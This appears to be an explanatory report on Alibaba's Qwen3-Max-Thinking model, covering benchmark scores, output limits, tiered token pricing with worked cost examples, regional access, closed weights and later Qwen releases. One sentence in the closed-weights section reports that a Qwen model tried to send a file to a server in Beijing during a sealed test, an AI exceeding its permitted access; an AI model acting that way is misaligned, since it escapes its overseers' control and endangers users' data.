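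A minimal program does not always lower scores, however. On the same leaderboard, OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent with mini-SWE-agent but 76.4 percent with Codex, OpenAI's own coding software. Both runs used the same model and the same 500 tasks, so the difference of more than six points was associated with the software alone.

Vals also limited each response to 32,000 tokens, about half the September preview's limit of 65,536. Vals generally uses the highest limit available, and 32,000 was the longest output it listed for the newer model. If the model's thinking counted towards the limit, it could have run out of tokens before finishing an answer.

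This would be most likely on hard mathematics and science questions, where the model does all its reasoning in a single response. A coding agent spreads its work over many responses, most of which only need to choose the next command. The figures from Artificial Analysis suggest that very long responses were uncommon, since the model generated 86 million tokens in more than 11,000 attempts at tasks, an average of fewer than 8,000 per attempt. The limit could have lowered the model's score somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a fall to 20th place.

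If 32,000 tokens was the most that Alibaba's service allowed, the limit did not obviously disadvantage Qwen compared with ordinary use, because customers faced the same restriction. Alibaba might have allowed longer outputs in its internal tests, but it did not publish the limit it used.

The reasoning mode remains a plausible cause, as Vals suggested. In the office-work ratings, the thinking preview also did worse than the earlier model that answered directly. But Vals compared two different versions of the model, so its results cannot separate the effect of thinking from other changes in training. Running the January snapshot on the same coding tasks with thinking on and off, and everything else unchanged, would help separate them.

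For someone choosing a coding model in February 2026, the difference between Alibaba's figures and the independent ones mattered more than its cause. In Alibaba's table, Qwen was within six points of the best model, but a buyer using a simple command-line agent might have found many better options.

### Human preferences and safety

Alibaba's launch post lists "alignment with human preferences" among the model's improvements. Its most striking evidence is a score of 90.2 on Arena-Hard v2. Language models judged the answers for both that benchmark and the GDPval-AA ratings, so neither result measures how often people would choose Qwen's answers over those of GPT-5.2 or Claude. The outside testers also did not check the Arena-Hard score.

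Alibaba Cloud's launch post has no safety results either. It does not link to a system card, the document where a developer reports its tests of a model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. None of the 19 benchmarks measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests, resists attempts to bypass its safeguards or avoids political questions.

The January index from Artificial Analysis did not cover politically sensitive subjects. On 1 December 2026, the company introduced a separate Safety Index, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis notes in its general testing rules that a provider's service may block some questions, which can lower a model's score, but it considers the effect too small to matter. That is reassuring about the index's accuracy, but the questions mostly concern science, business and programming,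 so they give little evidence of how Qwen handles politically sensitive subjects.

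## Price, access and replacement by later Qwen models

Alibaba priced Qwen3-Max-Thinking well below the leading American models for short requests, but not always for long ones. Three weeks after the launch, Alibaba was selling a cheaper model that it described as equally good with text.

### Ways to use the model

Anyone could use the model for free in Qwen Chat, while developers paid by the token through Model Studio. VentureBeat reported that the API accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so developers could switch from an OpenAI model by changing the web address and model name in their software. The API also accepts Anthropic's format, so programmers could use the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

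Access to the January model depended on where customers needed to store their data. Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026), updated on 16 February, shows that "qwen3-max" referred to the January model in Singapore and Beijing, but in Virginia it still referred to the September 2025 version, which has no thinking mode. Another service, which kept both data and computing in the United States, had no Max model. American companies that had to store their data in the country therefore could not get the January model directly from Alibaba at that time. VentureBeat also expected some American firms with strict national security requirements to be wary of any Chinese model.

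### What closed weights prevent

Alibaba did not release the weights, so customers could not run the model on their own servers and had to send every prompt to Alibaba or one of its partners. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that customers of an open model can choose a host with better privacy terms, including one that keeps no customer data. Hosts also compete on price. But few organisations could have run this model themselves. Even at one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters fill a terabyte of memory, and processing text takes more.

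Researchers could not inspect the model either. With the weights, anyone could have counted the experts in each layer and worked out how many parameters are active for each token. Alibaba has disclosed neither figure. Outsiders can still study how a closed model behaves. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed environment, Stan reported. A tester could detect a closed model doing the same, but could not look inside the model for the cause.

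Because Qwen3-Max-Thinking's weights are closed, developers also cannot fine-tune it independently, meaning train it further on their own data. A hospital or law firm could put its documents into the prompt, but could not build its own version of the model, as developers have done with the open Qwen models.

Keeping the weights private lets Alibaba control the price and take a share of every sale. If it had published them, other cloud companies could have sold access to the same model without paying to train it. Alibaba itself does this with some rivals' models. Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* lists Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro among the models available on Model Studio.

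### Prices rise with the length of the request

Alibaba set three price tiers based on the number of input tokens in a request. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. The international prices are from launch, and the mainland prices are from the February list.

| Input tokens in the request | International input | International output | Mainland China input | Mainland China output |
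|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,000 | 1.20 | 6.00 | 0.359 | 1.434 |
| 32,000 to 128,000 | 2.40 | 12.00 | 0.574 | 2.294 |
| Above 128,000 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 1.004 | 4.014 |

Artificial Analysis lists the top tier as ending at 256,000 tokens, the approximate size of the context window. Alibaba lists 252,000, because the model's maximum input is slightly shorter than the full window.

The tier applies to the whole request. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, its current price list, explains that a request with 100,000 input tokens pays the second tier's price on every token, including the first 32,000. For Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a longer input therefore also made the output more expensive. With 10,000 output tokens, two requests at international prices work out as follows:

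20,000 tokens in: 20,000 × $1.20/million + 10,000 × $6/million = $0.024 + $0.06 = $0.084

100,000 tokens in: 100,000 × $2.40/million + 10,000 × $12/million = $0.24 + $0.12 = $0.36

The second request has five times as much input and costs more than four times as much, because the output price has doubled too. If a developer could split it into five short requests with the same total output, the bill would halve to $0.18. The cost jumps at the boundary. With 10,000 output tokens, a request costs about 10 cents with 32,000 input tokens and about 20 cents with 33,000.

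The tiers matter most for agents, which reread a growing conversation at each step. If an agent makes 20 calls and each adds 5,000 tokens to the input, the last call has 100,000 input tokens and all 20 together have 1.05 million. The first six calls fall in the lowest tier and the other fourteen in the middle one, so the input costs $2.39, almost twice what it would cost at the lowest tier's price.

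Caching can reduce such costs, but Vals AI found that it worked less well with this model than with its predecessor. One possible reason is that Alibaba's February price table for international users lists caching for "qwen3-max", the general name that pointed to the January model, but not for the dated name, qwen3-max-2026-01-23. Developers who chose the dated name to avoid model changes may have lost the discount.

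In mainland China, the two requests above cost about 2 cents and 8 cents, or 26 and 22 percent of the international prices. The January model was also much cheaper there than the September version, which still cost $0.861 and $3.441 in the lowest tier. Outside China, Alibaba charged the same for both versions. The mainland figures are not entirely certain, because an overview on the same page lists the lowest Max prices as $0.459 and $1.836.

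VentureBeat listed an additional charge for web search of $10 per 1,000 calls, or one cent each, while the code interpreter and web extractor were free for a limited time. Eight searches cost about as much as the shorter request above. Search results also count as input, so they can push a request into a higher tier.

### The American models' list prices

VentureBeat's launch report compared prices using only Qwen's lowest tier. The next table applies the January 2026 list prices to the two example requests and gives a different result for the longer one.

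| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | 20,000 in, 10,000 out | 100,000 in, 10,000 out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | $1.20 to $3.00 | $6 to $15 | $0.08 | $0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $12 | $0.16 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 | $0.18 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25 | $0.35 | $0.75 |

Gemini's prices rose to $4 and $18 above 200,000 input tokens.

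On the short request, Qwen cost about half as much as Gemini or GPT-5.2 and a quarter as much as Claude. On the long request, it cost slightly more than Gemini and GPT-5.2. At list prices, Gemini cost as much as Qwen or less for inputs between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 was cheaper than Qwen in the middle tier when the input was more than about three times as long as the output, which is common when a model reads long documents.

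VentureBeat called the pricing "aggressive", and for ordinary questions it was. But price alone gave little reason to choose Qwen over Gemini for analysing contracts of 100 pages or more. DeepSeek was far cheaper than either. VentureBeat listed its V3.2-Exp model at $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens, so such a long request would cost about 3 cents.

### Price per token and price per task

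The examples above assume that every model writes 10,000 output tokens, but reasoning models differ widely in how much they think, and Alibaba bills thinking as output:

cost = input tokens × input price + (thinking tokens + answer tokens) × output price

If Qwen3-Max-Thinking uses 9,000 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for the answer, the output costs 6 cents in the lowest tier, including 0.6 cents for the visible answer. A rival model priced at twice as much per token would also cost 6 cents if it needed only 4,000 reasoning tokens for the same answer, so Qwen's lower list price would save nothing.

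In tests by Artificial Analysis, the January model wrote almost three times as many tokens as the November preview. Alibaba had kept its international price per token unchanged, so the same work cost considerably more. At $6 per million output tokens, the output for the tests would cost at least $516, compared with $180 for the preview.

In thinking mode, Alibaba limits each request to 81,920 tokens of reasoning and 32,768 tokens for the answer. This caps the cost of a request's output at 69 cents in the lowest price tier. The answer limit probably explains why Vals AI capped responses at 32,000 tokens.

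A buyer therefore needs to know the cost of a completed task, including failed attempts. If a model costs 8 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs 16 cents on average, plus the cost of detecting failures.

### Four later models

Alibaba replaced Qwen3-Max-Thinking in stages. The table uses international prices and the same two example requests.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Input / output price per million | Weights | 20,000 in | 100,000 in |
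|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | January | $1.20–3.00 / $6–15 | Closed | $0.08 | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | February | $0.40 / $2.40 up to 256,000 input tokens | Open for the Qwen3.5 series | $0.03 | $0.06 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May | $2.50 / $7.50 | Closed | $0.13 | $0.33 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | $2.00 / $6.00 | Open, with limits | $0.10 | $0.26 |
| Qwen4-Max | November | $1.50 / $4.50 | Closed at launch | $0.08 | $0.20 |

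Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted version of Qwen3.5, did the most to undercut the January model. Alibaba Cloud described it in its February list as "on par with Qwen3 Max" on text tasks. It also accepts images and video and has a context window of a million tokens. The longer example request costs less than a fifth as much as it did with Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) describes Qwen as an open-source series and puts Qwen3.5, the February model, at roughly a seventh the size of Qwen3.8-Max, which would be well under half a trillion parameters. If Alibaba's own comparison was fair, a model less than half the size of Qwen3-Max had caught up with it on text in three weeks. Matching Qwen3-Max would still have left Qwen3.5 behind the American models on the independent tests of early 2026.

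Qwen3.7-Max, the next full Max release, was a closed, text-only model with a higher price. It came much closer to the leading American models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports a score of 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, just behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (57.2) and ahead of the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash (55.3). Qwen3.7-Max ranked first among Chinese models and fifth or seventh overall, depending on how one counts the same model at different reasoning levels.

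Qwen3.7-Max also guessed much less. It scored 14 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, where the January model had scored −34. Its hallucination rate of 23 percent was the lowest among the leading models tested, partly because it declined to answer more than half the questions. Qwen3.7-Max was still far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in factual recall, which scored 33. It also remained wordy, using 97 million output tokens on the index when the average model used 35 million.

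In August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and published its weights within about a week. The downloadable version handles only text and lacks the full million-token context window. Its licence requires attribution from very large companies, such as those with more than 100 million monthly users. A company that sells access to the model or a coding assistant based on it needs a separate licence if that business earns more than $50 million a year.

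Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index, which placed it fifth overall. It was one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and two below Moonshot's Kimi K3. Qwen3.7-Max scored 47 on the same version of the index, down from 56.6 before Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

Qwen also ranked near the top on GDPval-AA v2, the newer version of the office-work test, which compares models' work directly. Its rating was 1,739, compared with 1,846 for Claude Opus 5 and 1,743 for Claude Fable 5. By the usual formula for such ratings, Qwen would win about 35 percent of comparisons with Opus 5 and almost half of those with Fable 5. On the earlier version, Qwen3-Max-Thinking would have won only 13 or 14 percent of comparisons with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

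In blind comparisons of web designs, people rated Qwen3.8-Max 19 points below Claude Opus 5, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. SiliconANGLE reports that it trailed Anthropic's strongest configuration by 37 points. Even the larger gap implies that Qwen would win about 45 percent of the votes.

The model cost more per task than its price per token would suggest. Its list prices were 20 percent lower than those of Qwen3.7-Max, but it cost $1.13 per task on the index, compared with $0.54 for Qwen3.7-Max. If the mix of input and output was similar, it must have used about two and a half times as many tokens. Kimi K3 scored higher and cost $0.86 per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower and cost $2.03.

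Alibaba opened a limited preview of **Qwen4-Max** on 11 November and released the model on 16 November. It also has 2.4 trillion parameters, but Alibaba did not publish the weights at launch. Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights, though Stan's article describes withholding them as a break with earlier Qwen flagships.

The published scores for Qwen4-Max come from Alibaba. Like Qwen3-Max-Thinking in January, the model did very well on some tests and fell far behind competitors on others. It scored 75.7 on DeepSWE v1.1, a coding test, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a command line, it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

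Alibaba also said the average cost of a task on its internal Work360 test had fallen from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67. The 25 percent cut in list prices would alone reduce the cost to about $3.32. The remaining drop, from $3.32 to $1.67, would have to come from using fewer tokens.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking had price tiers that made long requests expensive, but the newer Max models charge a single rate for inputs of up to a million tokens. The premium for foreign customers is also much smaller. In the lowest tier, the January model cost more than three times as much in Singapore as in mainland China. According to Alibaba Cloud's current list, the difference is 56 percent for Qwen3.7-Max, 25 percent for Qwen3.8-Max and 9 percent for Qwen4-Max. The gap narrowed mostly because prices in China rose. Qwen4-Max costs 10 yuan (about $1.37) per million input tokens there, nearly four times the January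 model's lowest price.

### Lin Junyang's departure and the future of open releases

Lin Junyang, who had led the Qwen team's technical work, left in March 2026, and Alibaba reorganised the team. His departure raised the question of whether the company would keep releasing open models.

*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* connects the change in leadership with Alibaba's later decisions to keep the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max closed and to start charging for Qwen Code, its command-line coding tool. The article interprets these decisions as a sign that Alibaba wanted to earn money from its best models rather than reach as many developers as possible.

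The other interpretation is that the reorganisation changed Alibaba's open-weights policy little. Alibaba had kept its Max models closed since January 2025, more than a year before Lin left, and it continued to release the weights of smaller models after his departure, including Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In August it also released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, going further than it had under Lin.

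The timing of that release suggests competition mattered more than who was in charge. Moonshot and Zhipu took turns leading the open-weight rankings while Alibaba held back its largest models, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max days after Moonshot made Kimi K3 available. Three months later, Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, which fits the revenue interpretation better, but it may still later release smaller Qwen models with open weights, as it has before.

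### Retirement of the January model

Alibaba Cloud appears to have stopped selling the January model. Its current price list has no entry for qwen3-max or its January snapshot among the Max models, although it still includes the February snapshot of Qwen3.5-Plus and an older-style model called qwen-max, which has no thinking mode.

The date of its withdrawal is less clear. In February, Alibaba said it typically kept a snapshot for one month after releasing the next. Under its current *Model decommissioning policy*, Alibaba Cloud promises at least three months' notice before it shuts down a stable model. New users lose access when the notice appears, existing users may face lower request limits, and all calls fail once the model is shut down. Alibaba also removes the model's documentation at that point, which would explain the missing price.

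The policy lists groups of models that Alibaba retired on dates including 30 May and 10 October 2026, and another group that it is due to retire on 19 January 2027. Separate notices name the models, so the policy does not confirm which group included the January snapshot.

EmpirioLabs, a reseller, told customers in *Qwen3 Max Thinking* that requests to the model would fail after 8 July 2026. That may have been the reseller's own deadline, since it matches none of the dates in Alibaba's policy. EmpirioLabs' *Qwen3 Max Preview* gives 10 October for the older preview, which does match a date in the policy.

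Customers should be able to move to Qwen4-Max fairly easily because it accepts the same OpenAI and Anthropic request formats, and it costs less for both example requests. It can't replace Qwen3-Max-Thinking for researchers, though. Because the older model is closed, once Alibaba shuts it down, nobody outside the company can repeat the tests that Artificial Analysis and Vals AI ran in January and February, or try the comparisons they left out.
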